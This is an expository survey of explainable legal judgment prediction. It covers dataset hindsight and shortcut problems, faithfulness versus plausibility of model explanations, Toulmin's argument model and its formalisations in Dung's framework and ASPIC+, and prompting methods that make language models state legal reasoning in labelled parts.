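# Toulmin-style arguments in explainable legal judgment prediction

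## What judgment prediction is and three ways to check its reasons

Legal judgment prediction means forecasting a court's decision from a description of the case. Researchers have worked on it for decades, but most of the machine-learning systems they built returned an outcome with little or no explanation. Large language models, when asked how a court will rule, give both a forecast and a page of legal argument for it. A judge or lawyer who wants to use the forecast has to decide how far to trust that argument. One proposal for making this easier is to have the model divide its argument into the parts that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished: facts, rule, authority for the rule, strength, exceptions and conclusion.

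The input is usually a statement of facts, from a paragraph to several pages long. The output depends on the court. For the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, the model predicts whether there was a violation. For the 2.6 million criminal cases in CAIL2018, the best-known Chinese collection, it predicts the article of law, the charge and the prison term. For the Supreme Court of India, it predicts whether the appeal succeeds. These labels simplify a good deal. For example, *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) counts an Indian appeal as won if the court accepts any part of it.

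Nigam and colleagues treated prediction and explanation as two tasks and had models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo do both. More recently, in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law in freedom-of-expression cases from the European court, about 5,000 words per case. The model returned a yes or no and a series of titled paragraphs assessing the complaint. The paragraphs matter more for legal work because, as T.Y.S.S., Ashley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, lawyers need to know why a result is the proper application of the law, in a form that an appeal court can review.

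### Facts written after the decision

Most of the facts in these datasets come from the finished judgment. Judges already know who won when they write up the facts, and they tend to leave out what turned out not to matter. A model may therefore be inferring the decision from text that the decision shaped, which is much easier than forecasting it.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) measures how much easier it is to predict the European court's rulings from its final judgments than from documents written earlier. Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same classifiers on the same cases twice, first on the facts section of the final judgment and then on the "communicated case", a summary of the applicant's complaint that the Court sends to the government, often years before it rules. They scored both versions with F1, which runs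 from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer with the share of cases deserving that answer that it finds. On cases decided in 2019, the best classifier scored 0.92 using the judgments and 0.64 using the earlier summaries. Test years 2016 to 2018 showed the same pattern. For 2020 the gap disappeared because the scores from judgments fell to around 0.6, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not find out why.

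Hindsight probably explains only part of that gap. The communicated case gives only the applicant's side, so the classifier lost real information about the case as well as clues to the outcome.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) searched directly for wording that gives away the outcome. They used 33,158 individual claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, each with a short summary of the facts written by a language model that had been told to leave out the outcome. Human annotators still found outcome-revealing language in about a quarter of the test claims. The team then had a language model pick out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to disclose the result, such as "claimant failed to", and trained a simple classifier on those phrases alone. It achieved an F1 score of 56.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 62.3 for the classifier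 that used all 5,000 phrases. Two employment-law specialists who worked from the same summaries scored about 51.

Then Watson and colleagues deleted the 200 phrases and trained again from scratch. The score was 61.6, hardly lower than before.

The classifier used the shortcut but did not depend on it. This is more encouraging for the field than the first result suggests, but both numbers need caveats. One of the supposed giveaways, "unauthorised deduction from", is the start of the name of a common wage claim, which a claimant knows when filing. A law professor who sorted a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model on only 53% of them. The 56.1 therefore reflects both leaked outcomes and legitimate information about the type of claim. Deleting phrases also does not correct for a judge's choice of which facts to mention, so 61.6 is not a clean estimate of forecasting skill either.

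When most cases in a dataset have the same outcome, a system can also score well by always predicting that outcome, so its accuracy means little without that baseline for comparison. Raina and colleagues report results for 22 cases from the European court. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched that figure under two of the three prompts they tried and beat it by one case under the third. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), a study of Czech family law, cites a systematic review that lists imbalanced datasets and faulty labels among the field's persistent problems, and T.Y.S.S. and colleagues mention inconsistencies in the European court's own metadata.

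Language models raise a further concern because they may have been trained on the judgment or commentary on it. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised well-known cases, so they chose recent ones, though some of these still predated GPT-5.4's knowledge cut-off. According to *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultations with laypeople in China, prediction methods also generally assume a professionally written description of the case, which a tenant typing her story into a chatbot does not provide.

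### What a harder task looks like

Some of this can be fixed. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the outcomes of 102,721 American civil cases, making a new forecast at every filing from only what was on the record by then. It includes settlement as a possible outcome, whereas most studies look only at cases that reached judgment. The system got 61% of forecasts right, against 45% for always guessing "settlement". For the one filing in twenty where it gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95 to 97% of the time. The forecasts came from decision trees, with a language model used to extract information from the filings, and the strongest predictor was the outcomes of similar earlier cases. The system gives no legal argument, so it is a benchmark only for the forecasting half of the job. The results also suggest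 that some of the error cannot be removed, because in the hardest cases, adding more information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers did not improve the forecasts.

*AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) is the key dataset for the explaining half of the task. It contains 471 negligence cases, nearly all of them appeals, from Illinois, Arkansas and New Mexico. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that results in harm. The higher court affirmed the earlier ruling in 233 cases, reversed it in 173 and did some of each in 65, so the outcomes are more balanced than in the European sample, where "violation" dominates. Three final-year law students at Oxford, working under an experienced legal scholar, marked the passages in every case that stated the facts, the procedural history, the relevant precedents, the application of law to the facts, and the outcome.

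Those markings let researchers give a model one layer of the case at a time. Sesodia and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given the facts and the procedural history, the models had F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.48, compared with 0.27 for random guessing. Adding the precedents lowered all three scores slightly. Adding the court's application of the law raised them to between 0.65 and 0.70, but the task is then closer to reading comprehension, since the court has nearly stated its decision by that point.

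The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would surely score higher. The result for precedents was flat. A judgment usually identifies a precedent by name and reference, which helps only a reader who knows what the case decided. When Sesodia and colleagues asked two of the models to summarise cases from their citations, the models rarely produced more than the citation itself. The models also did no better than chance at identifying which of 36 legal concepts a case involved, and only slightly better than chance on average when the concepts were grouped under three broad headings. A model that does this poorly can still write a paragraph that names a duty of care and cites three authorities.

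AnnoCaseLaw is still partly exposed to hindsight, because its facts also come from opinions that courts wrote after deciding. Sesodia and colleagues argue that appeals are decided on legal error, so the facts are settled and the court has little reason to slant them. That seems reasonable for appeals, but it doesn't apply to trials, where the facts are often in dispute.

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, built a benchmark to address that gap. It adds the missing step, legal fact prediction, in which the model uses the plaintiff's claims and both sides' evidence to predict what the judge will find happened, before it predicts the ruling. One of the 657 Chinese civil cases concerns a restaurant that rented its premises. The landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan and submitted evidence that the restaurant was still there on 7 July 2023. The restaurant submitted an application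 to close and a chat record to show that it had left on 31 May. The judge found that it had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded about 36,000 yuan. If a dataset included the finding that the tenant remained in the premises, the model would not have to resolve most of that dispute.

Four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% accuracy when they predicted rulings directly from the evidence. Having them predict the facts first raised this to 48.2%, and giving them the judge's own facts raised it to 50.5%. The differences are small, partly because all three figures are low. Conflict between the parties made a bigger difference. From evidence alone, the models averaged 51.6% when the defendant had submitted nothing and 43.6% when both sides had submitted evidence. Even this benchmark is easier than a real case file, because Liu and colleagues had to take the descriptions of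 the evidence from published judgments.

A side experiment in the same study changed only the order of the evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast a complete loss for the plaintiff in about 2% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18% when the defendant's did. GPT-4o's loss forecasts barely changed, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. But no competent legal argument would cite the order of the exhibits as a reason, so any reasons a model wrote for a forecast that depended on that order would have to be about something else.

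### Three questions about one answer

When a prediction comes with reasons, we can check whether the prediction is right, whether the argument is legally sound, and whether the stated reasons produced the prediction. People tend to take a good result on one check as evidence about the others, but a prediction can pass one and fail another. Three invented cases show how.

A tenant sues for the return of her deposit. The model predicts that she will win and gives the reason that a landlord who misses a fourteen-day deadline loses any claim for damage. She does win, but the jurisdiction has no such deadline, and the court ruled for her because the landlord could not prove the damage. The prediction counts as correct if only outcomes are scored, but a lawyer who relies on its reason in a later case may plead a rule that does not exist.

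Raina and colleagues do not treat accuracy as a measure of reasoning, because a forecast can be wrong when context is missing or the question was open. For example, a model might be asked to predict the outcome when a cyclist sues a town council over a pothole. It finds the right statute and correctly states that a council has a defence if it inspects its roads with reasonable care. Because the file records monthly inspections, it predicts that the council will win. At trial, the inspector admits that he used to skip that street, and the council loses, even though the model's argument was legally sound on the facts it had.

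The last case is harder to spot. A warehouse dismisses a worker after two written warnings and a hearing. The model predicts that the dismissal will stand and cites the warnings and the hearing, which are the right reasons. Someone then deletes both from the description, so that nothing in it justifies the dismissal, and runs the model again. The model still predicts a win for the employer. Its prediction was based on something other than the sound argument it gave, perhaps the company's name or the order of the documents.

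The explanation in the warehouse case lacks what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader, faithful or not. The two are easy to confuse when experts do the grading. Nigam and colleagues had three legal experts rate 25 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations from 1 to 5. With the fullest input and a prompt to think step by step, the explanations averaged 3.73 for clarity and 4.27 for how well they led to the predicted result. These are respectable scores for plausibility, but they don't establish faithfulness, since the warehouse explanation would have scored as well.

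An explanation is checkable if a reader can find a specific error in it with reasonable effort. A reader can verify "The tenant gave notice on 31 May (paragraph 14)" in a minute, but "Having regard to all the circumstances" is too vague to be wrong. Other statements are definite but slow to check. Confirming that no exception applies, for example, may take a morning of research. Dividing an argument into parts could plausibly make a misread fact or an invented rule easier to find. It is much less clear that it could expose the fault in the warehouse case, because a reader who has only the text cannot find a fault that lies outside it.

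The reader also cannot inspect the hidden reasoning behind the text. In the tests by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used on average between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens (fragments of words) of hidden reasoning per case. OpenAI does not release that reasoning, and the summary it may return instead was empty for half the cases under one prompt. Raina and colleagues graded only the visible assessment and compared the hidden part to a student's notes in an exam or a court's private deliberations.

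The comparison is partly sound. People read a judgment without first asking for the judge's private notes, and a lawyer looking for an argument to use in a brief can test it on its merits, wherever it came from. But the comparison doesn't hold for a lawyer who relies on the forecast. Suppose the warehouse's lawyer reads the explanation and tells the company that it is safe because it gave two warnings. She may well be right about the law, but the model's forecast doesn't support her advice, because it would have been the same if the company had given no warnings.

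## Toulmin's six parts of an argument and when an argument is defeated

A lawyer who cannot tell how a forecast was produced can still check whether the argument printed with it is legally sound. Toulmin's model helps because it separates statements that she would verify in different ways. Toulmin developed it in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) to argue with fellow philosophers, rather than to help lawyers. Those philosophers took formal deduction as the pattern for all good reasoning, and Toulmin thought the courts had a better one. Logicians had sorted everything into premises and conclusions, whereas lawyers distinguish between claims, testimony, interpretations of a statute, disputes about whether the statute is valid and pleas for exemption from it.

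### Harry and the statutes

Toulmin builds the model by imagining a claim and someone who keeps challenging it. The claim is that Harry is a British subject. The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin called such facts data, and a later textbook he co-wrote calls them grounds. The challenger may accept the fact and still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts about Harry would not help, because the same question would arise about each of them. The answer has to be a general rule, called the warrant. Here the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

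If the challenger doubts the rule itself, the arguer can cite its backing, in this case the statutes on the nationality of people born in British colonies. The backing is a fact, such as that Parliament passed an act with certain words in a certain year, while the warrant is a rule that permits a type of conclusion from a type of fact. What counts as backing varies by subject. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) gives two more of Toulmin's examples, in which a system of classification backs the rule that a whale is a mammal, and statistics back the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim.

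The nationality rule has exceptions, so the claim needs a qualifier, "presumably", and the argument needs a rebuttal that states the exceptions. Toulmin gives two: both of Harry's parents were aliens (foreign nationals), or Harry has become a naturalised American.

Each part can be challenged in a different way. Someone who doubts the ground would ask for a birth certificate. Someone who doubts the warrant or its backing would look up the statutes to check that they contain the rule and were in force at the time. A challenger could object to the qualifier if the rule is too weak to justify "presumably", and she could find out about Harry's parents to see whether the rebuttal applies. Toulmin compares the distinction between data and warrants to the one courts draw between questions of fact and questions of law.

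Whether a statement is a ground or the denial of an exception affects who has to prove it. The birth of Toulmin's Harry in Bermuda is enough to presume that he is British, and nobody has to show that his parents were not aliens until somebody raises the point. Statutes do not always work this way. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, describe an influential translation of the British Nationality Act into a logic program, in which the rule for people born in the United Kingdom includes having a qualifying parent among its conditions. If nothing is known about the parents, Harry is presumably British, but a child under that rule has not yet established a claim to citizenship. A language model that treats such a condition as an exception misstates the law, even if it mentions all the right facts.

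The layout includes the authority behind the rule but not the evidence behind the facts. In another of Toulmin's examples, a prosecutor says that a driver called Wilkinson broke the Road Traffic Acts. The datum is that two policemen will testify to timing him at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area. The warrant covers a man who "is proved to have driven" faster than 30, but the argument has no step from the testimony to that proof. Toulmin knew that people dispute facts, and his solution was to settle the fact in a preliminary argument before resuming the main one.

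### The judicial syllogism

Lawyers have long described a judgment as a judicial syllogism, made up of a rule, the facts and a conclusion. Rodríguez (2024), in *Legal Adjudication, Material Corecctness, and Moral Objectivity*, discusses an example: whoever kills another person must be punished, John killed someone, so John should be punished. The rule corresponds to Toulmin's warrant, the facts to his grounds and the conclusion to his claim.

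The legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski distinguished two ways in which such a decision can be justified. It has internal justification if the conclusion follows from the premises that the judge chose. It has external justification if those premises are themselves right, so that the judge has read the law correctly and the evidence supports the facts. (Some writers use "external" to mean morally acceptable, which is a different matter.)

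Internal justification is easy to produce. The model's argument for the tenant who wanted her deposit back is internally justified because its conclusion follows from the fourteen-day rule, even though that rule does not exist.

Rodríguez argues, against some theorists, that internal justification is not enough even in easy cases, where a clear rule fits clear facts. His argument is convincing because someone has to establish that the clear rule is the correct one before anyone can call a case easy. The point applies to routine forecasts too, since a busy reader is probably least likely to check a fluent argument about an ordinary tenancy.

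Toulmin's model includes the authority for the rule, which he calls backing, and the syllogism does not. The bigger difference is how they handle exceptions. Suppose John acted in self-defence. In the syllogism, if the rule covers everyone who kills, the conclusion still follows, and the only way to avoid it is to reject or rewrite the rule. A drafter could add "and did not act in self-defence" to the conditions, and do the same for every other defence, but the prosecutor would then have to disprove all of them in every case, even those nobody had raised. With Toulmin's rebuttal, the conclusion holds unless someone shows that an exception applies.

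Verheij (2005) concludes in *Evaluating Arguments Based on Toulmin's Scheme* that the rebuttal is the only part that requires a real departure from standard logic. Adding premises to a deduction never removes its conclusion, but a single new fact can remove the conclusion of an argument that has exceptions.

### A test for when an argument stands

Toulmin described what an argument contains but gave no test for whether it succeeds. Verheij calls this a major omission, because Harry's birthplace does not justify the claim if his parents were aliens.

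The usual remedy comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who took his principle from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) considers only which arguments attack which and ignores what is inside them.

Formally, Dung starts with a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some argument in S attacks the attacker. A cautious reader should first accept every argument that has no attackers, then add every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeat until there is nothing to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

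If two arguments attack each other and no other argument intervenes, a cautious reader accepts neither. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. Dung also defines bolder methods, under which a reader may adopt either side as long as the chosen set of arguments attacks every argument that attacks it.

ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007, adds a definition of what counts as an attack. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) explains the framework's three kinds of attack with a story about a man called John. A jogger believes that John was in Holland Park one morning and concludes that he was in London. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's evidence attacks the jogger's premise that John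 was in Holland Park, and an attack on a premise is called undermining.

Suppose the jogger now gives her reason for the premise: she saw John in the park. That he was there is now a conclusion, drawn by a fallible step from what she saw. Jan's evidence supports the opposite conclusion, so it now rebuts hers. (This use of "rebut" is narrower than Toulmin's.) Then it emerges that the police suspect John of a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This undercuts Jan's evidence, meaning that it attacks the step from Jan saying something to it being true, because a friend has a reason to lie. It does not show where John was.

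ASPIC+ also allows premises and rules that cannot be attacked. These premises are treated as certain, and these rules are deductive and written with →. Fallible rules are written with ⇒.

### Toulmin's arguments as a formal system

In *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* (2026), Bex and Prakken fit Toulmin's parts into this framework. Their basic argument has the form "grounds, so (qualifier) claim, since warrant, on account of backing, except when rebuttal." The definition is recursive, so arguments can contain other arguments. In the simplest case, the grounds and backing are bare statements, but a ground can also be the claim of another argument. For example, the ground that Harry was born in Bermuda can follow from an entry in a register.

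The warrant can also be the claim of another argument, which then takes the place of the backing. Bex and Prakken illustrate this with Toulmin's example of Petersen, who is a Swede and therefore almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The warrant about Swedes is supported by an argument from a sample in which fewer than 2% were Catholic. That argument has its own exception, which applies if the sample is biased.

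Argument B attacks argument A if and only if B's claim is the rebuttal in A or in an argument contained in A. For example, if A includes "except when R" and B concludes R, then B attacks A.

Translated into ASPIC+, a fallible warrant becomes this rule:

w: G1, ..., Gn, Backed(w), ~R ⇒ C

Here w names the rule, G1 to Gn are the grounds and C is the claim. Backed(w) means that the backing establishes the rule as valid. The last condition, ~R, is the assumption that the exception does not apply. Nobody has to prove ~R, but an argument for R removes it, and the rule then no longer gives C. Backed(w) and ~R are separate conditions because a valid rule can still fail to apply in a particular case. A repealed statute applies to nobody, but a statute in force may not apply to Harry because he falls under an exception.

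Prakken and Sartor point out that this treatment of exceptions, which assumes something is false until someone shows it is true, is reasonable for exceptional circumstances but not for facts that the law requires a person to establish. For example, if a benefit depends on being unmarried, the applicant has to prove they are unmarried.

Bex and Prakken interpret Toulmin's rebuttal (R) as an undercutter, a reason why the warrant does not apply in this case. Their translation lists ~R among the argument's premises, so an argument for R formally undermines the original argument, with the same effect as undercutting it. They also prove that the translation preserves every attack, so an argument has the same status in either system.

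### Harry's case in three arguments

A small invented dispute shows how acceptance changes as arguments come in.

- **A.** Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, since people born there generally are, on account of the nationality statutes, except when both his parents were aliens.
- **B.** A colonial register lists both of Harry's parents as American citizens, so presumably both his parents were aliens, since such entries are generally accurate, on account of the rules for keeping the register, except when the entry describes a different couple.
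- **C.** The entry gives the husband's age as nineteen and Harry's father was forty that year, so presumably the entry describes a different couple, since a gap that large generally means a different person, on account of experience with such registers, except when the clerk miscopied the age.

At first, A is the only argument. It has no attackers, so the grounded extension is {A} and Harry is presumably British. In the ASPIC+ rule, ~R holds by default.

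Then someone produces B, whose claim is A's rebuttal, so B attacks A. A does not attack B, because being a British subject is not an exception to anything in B. We start again from the empty set. The first round accepts B, which has no attackers. The second round cannot add A, because B attacks A and nothing attacks B. The grounded extension is {B}, and A is defeated.

Harry may still be British, because B removes only one reason for thinking so and he may have another. When a claim's only argument has failed, a forecaster still has to predict what the court will do, which usually depends on which side had to prove the claim.

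Now a new argument, C, attacks B. The first round accepts C, which has no attackers. The second round adds A, because its only attacker is B and C attacks B. A third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the argument for Harry's citizenship is accepted again.

Verheij calls this reinstatement and gives an example from Dutch tort law. Breaking someone's window violates a property right, which makes it unlawful under article 6:162 of the Civil Code. A person who broke it on an official's command has a justification. If the official had no authority to give the command, the justification fails and the act is unlawful after all.

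A can be defeated again if someone shows that the clerk miscopied the age, because that defeats C and reinstates B. An accepted argument is therefore only one that has survived the objections made so far. If a language model writes A and nobody looks for B, A is accepted because no one has objected to it.

### Objections that do not count

Suppose instead that a birth certificate shows Harry was born in London, that Parliament had repealed the statute before he was born, or that his mother held a British passport, which contradicts B's claim that both parents were aliens. A court would want to hear any of these objections, but none of them counts as an attack in Bex and Prakken's logic, which models grounds and backings in ASPIC+ as certain premises. A direct counterclaim has no effect either, because the system uses negation only to mark exceptions, so B would still defeat A even with the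 passport in evidence.

Bex and Prakken justify these limits as faithful to Toulmin, who did not consider attacks on grounds or backings. The result is very restrictive as a model of what courts do. For example, the Chinese landlord and restaurant in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues disagreed about when the tenant had left, which is a dispute about a ground.

A writer can close part of the gap by spelling out more of the argument. If A contains a supporting argument that Harry was born in Bermuda because a register records it, except when the entry is a forgery, then an argument that the entry is a forgery does attack A. The same method works for a statute that is valid except when repealed. But opponents can still use only the exceptions that the writer included. Argument A lists alien parents as an exception but not naturalisation, so proof that Harry had become an American would not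 defeat it.

A careless argument is therefore harder to defeat than a careful one. This is a serious problem if the logic is used to grade language models' arguments, which is one of the uses Bex and Prakken propose. They are more persuasive when they use the logic to identify what existing systems leave out. For example, they note that a Korean system for generating counterarguments in criminal cases has no backings.

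The qualifier also matters little. "Necessarily" and "certainly" mark a deductive argument, which has no rebuttal. All other qualifiers, from "very likely" to "maybe", have the same effect, and every attack succeeds. An argument that Harry's parents were "maybe" aliens therefore defeats an argument that he is "in all probability" British. Bex and Prakken leave the relation between qualifiers and strength for future work.

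The full ASPIC+ framework permits all three kinds of attack, so someone could add the birth certificate, the repeal and the passport by treating more premises as uncertain and introducing ordinary negation. Someone would then have to rank the arguments, because the passport argument and B would attack each other, like the two arguments about Nixon. Without a ranking, the cautious method would accept neither of them, and it would not accept A either.

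Modgil and Prakken describe two ways of ranking arguments and show that they can give opposite answers. In their example, a professor snores in a university library. One rule says that the library may deny access to people who misbehave, and a weaker rule says that it may not deny access to professors. The step from snoring to misbehaving is weaker than both rules. If only the last rule in each argument counts, the professor loses access. If the weakest element counts, the professor keeps access, because the argument for denying it relies on the step from snoring to misbehaving. Modgil and Prakken report the view that the last-rule method suits legal rules, and suggest that the weakest-element method may suit reasoning about facts. A judgment usually involves both, so a program that evaluates judgments would need more than one ranking method.

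### Verheij's broader reading

Verheij had formalised Toulmin's scheme two decades earlier, in a system that evaluates individual statements instead of whole arguments. Each statement is evaluated as justified, defeated or neither. He expresses the warrant's role as W > (D > C), meaning that if the warrant holds, the datum supports the claim.

This gives an opponent five possible targets, and Verheij counts an attack on any of them as a kind of rebuttal. She can dispute the datum, by showing that Harry was born in London, or the claim, by showing that he has become an American. She can dispute the warrant, for instance by arguing that people born in Bermuda are normally French. She can also attack the connection between this datum and this claim, D > C. Or she can accept the warrant in general but deny that it applies here, which is an attack on the whole conditional W > (D > C). Verheij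 suggests that the alien parents are an objection of this kind. In that case, the statement that Harry is British is neither justified nor defeated. If naturalisation counts directly against the claim, the statement is defeated, which is more informative for a reader who wants to know the outcome.

Bex and Prakken depart from Verheij's reading. Toulmin asked whether someone could defend an argument in a proper dispute, so they think a logic should evaluate arguments rather than statements. They object that Verheij represents the warrant twice, once as W and once as D > C, when it should be a rule that leads directly from grounds to claim. They also note that he concentrates on single steps and does not work out arguments with several grounds, chains of arguments or arguments for warrants, although his system would allow them.

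Bex and Prakken's case is weakest on rebuttals. They argue that a rebuttal only makes the warrant inapplicable, relying on the later textbook, where Toulmin and his co-authors describe exceptions that withdraw the warrant's authority. But in the 1958 book Toulmin also describes exceptions that defeat the conclusion, and Verheij's list includes both kinds. Bex and Prakken's definition better explains how a long legal argument fits together, but Verheij's five targets are more useful for finding what is wrong with one, because they include disputes about the facts and about whether the rule is good law.

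## How language models are made to state a legal conclusion in parts

A language model asked how a court will rule usually answers in continuous prose, which may run the rule, its authority and any exceptions together or omit some of them. Researchers have tried several ways to make the model state these parts separately. They usually change only the prompt (the text the model receives along with the case), and they usually ask for fewer than Toulmin's six parts.

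### Prompting for a syllogism

Early attempts used the judicial syllogism. The prompt in *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) began with one sentence explaining that the major premise is the law, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment. The case came next, followed by the instruction "Let us use legal syllogism to think and output the judgment". The model, a version of GPT-3, answered in those three labelled parts without any examples in the prompt.

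Jiang and Yang tested the method on 800 criminal cases from CAIL2018, 100 for each of eight charges. With it, GPT-3 named the right charge in 68.5% of cases, compared with 64.5% when asked for the judgment alone and 58.8% when told to think step by step. The gain is modest, and the cases were fairly easy. Jiang and Yang chose common charges, most of which GPT-3 already handled well. On a full test set, GPT-3 was right only about 30% of the time when asked for the judgment alone.

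A robbery case suggests why thinking step by step did worse. The defendant kicked the victim to the ground and took a phone worth 840 yuan. Working step by step, GPT-3 treated the kick and the taking as separate acts and answered "theft and assault". With the syllogism, it first stated the law on robbery and then applied it to both acts.

Starting from the rule also determines which facts the answer leaves out. In a theft case, the step-by-step answer mentioned that the thief had surrendered to the police and that the victim had forgiven him, and then listed "surrender" as a crime. The syllogism omitted both facts. Jiang and Yang count this as an advantage, which is fair if the task is to name the charge. But surrender and forgiveness usually affect the sentence, so a defence lawyer checking a predicted prison term would want to see them.

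The labelled rule also exposed mistakes. In one negligence case, GPT-3 gave "Negligent causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury" as its major premise, and so named the wrong charge. In a robbery case, it cited Article 266 of the Criminal Law instead of the correct Article 263, but still reached the right verdict.

Deng, Pei and colleagues, in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, built a dataset around the same idea. For the major premise, a model retrieves the relevant articles of law. For the minor premise, it describes four elements of the crime: who is responsible, whether they acted intentionally or negligently, which protected interest they harmed, and what happened. The conclusion explains why an article applies and gives the charge and sentence. ChatGPT drafted all of this, and 22 people with a legal background corrected the drafts for 11,239 Chinese cases.

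This division lets researchers score each premise separately. ChatGPT's answer matched the corrected text on who was responsible in over 99% of cases, but on the protected interest in only 48%. Three other models matched the corrected text on the protected interest in 9% to 18% of cases. The comparison is biased toward ChatGPT because the corrected text began as ChatGPT's draft.

### Supplying the unstated warrant

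The major premise in criminal law is usually an article that someone can look up, but people tend to leave the warrant unstated in everyday arguments, so a model has to infer it. Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024), in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, found that adding "According to Toulmin model" after an argument was enough to make GPT-4 sort it into Toulmin's parts.

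In one two-stage method, the model first picks out the claim and the reasons. A program then rewrites each reason as an argument of the form "reason, therefore claim", and the model receives the same prompt again and supplies the warrant for that step. The final output is a claim, a reason and a warrant, without the other three parts of Toulmin's model (backing, qualifier and rebuttal).

The phrase probably works because models have seen many worked examples. Gupta and colleagues randomly sampled 100 web documents that mention Toulmin and found a worked breakdown of an argument in 21% of them. More general requests did much worse. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain the logical steps in an argument, only 38% of its replies contained anything relevant to the claim, the reasons or the warrant.

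Two freelancers with graduate-level expertise in composition and rhetoric rated the warrants. A warrant was acceptable if it fully explained the link between reason and claim, was not trivial, and had to hold for the claim to follow. Across 300 judgments for each source, the raters accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants, 45.7% of human-written ones and 26.3% of those from Llama 2, an older open model.

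These results do not establish that GPT-4 states rules better than people do. The two raters agreed only slightly more often than chance. The arguments came from news comments and short everyday texts, and no lawyer took part. The criteria also test whether the argument needs the warrant, not whether the warrant is true. The fourteen-day deadline in the tenant's case would pass because her claim depends on it, even though no such deadline exists.

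GPT-4 named all six of Toulmin's terms in 97% of its replies, but it did not always supply content for each one. In a published example about the death penalty, it wrote that the qualifier and backing "are not explicitly stated in the argument". That is a proper answer when analysing someone else's argument, but it is no use in a forecast, where the model is making the argument and has to supply the authority itself. For the rebuttal, the same reply gave the view that capital punishment is no solution because courts make mistakes. This is an opposing argument, whereas Bex and Prakken would require an exception to the warrant.

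### Questioning a plan before answering

*Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) uses Toulmin's parts to test a model's reasoning before the model gives its final answer. The model first writes a plan, divided into premises and conclusions. It then answers eight questions about the plan, each about one or more of Toulmin's parts.

| Question about the plan | Part it tests |
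|---|---|
| Does it start from clearly defined premises? | Grounds |
| Do evidence or accepted facts support the premises? | Grounds |
| Does it connect premises and conclusions logically? | Warrant |
| Are those connections valid? | Warrant |
| Does it avoid fallacies and logical errors? | Warrant, backing |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Claim |
| Does it agree with established knowledge or principles? | Backing |
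| Is the conclusion plausible and reasonable? | Claim, qualifier, rebuttal |

If at least seven answers are yes, the model follows the plan and gives its answer. Otherwise it writes a new plan. After five failed rounds, five yes answers are enough, and after ten, the model uses its latest plan even if it still falls short.

Castagna and colleagues tried this with five models on 40 reasoning and maths problems, none of them legal, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Scores were about 5% higher on average than with plain or step-by-step prompts. Some of the improvement came from writing a plan. When they tested two of the models without the eight questions, between about 20% and 70% of the gain remained.

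The method has weaknesses for legal work. The model marks its own plan, and because the pass mark is seven, a plan can pass despite failing any one question, including the one about evidence. Exceptions come up only in the last question, which asks whether the conclusion is plausible, and a forecast can be plausible even if it overlooks a defence. Castagna and colleagues also never saw the method produce an answer that the model would not sometimes have given without it, so it is unlikely to help with a statute that the model does not know.

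### Following the order of an Indian judgment

Another approach takes its parts from the way courts write. Researchers who study Indian judgments label sentences by rhetorical role, which is a sentence's function in the document, such as stating facts, citing a precedent or giving the ruling. Khatri, Yusuf and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Definitions and Segmentations for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, used these roles in three ways. They grouped the case text under role headings, defined the roles in the prompt, and had the model write its answer in stages. In the staged version, the model writes an analysis, then the ratio (the legal reason for the decision), then the ruling. At each later stage, it receives the text it has already written.

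The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on about 12,000 cases. The F1 score, out of 100, was 63.0 with neither definitions nor stages, 64.5 with definitions, 67.3 with stages, and 66.9 with both.

The improvement from definitions may not be worthwhile. With them, the model predicted a win for the plaintiff more often, so it missed fewer real wins but wrongly predicted a win in 55% of the cases the plaintiff lost, up from 43%. Writing in stages is the more convincing result because it reduced both kinds of error.

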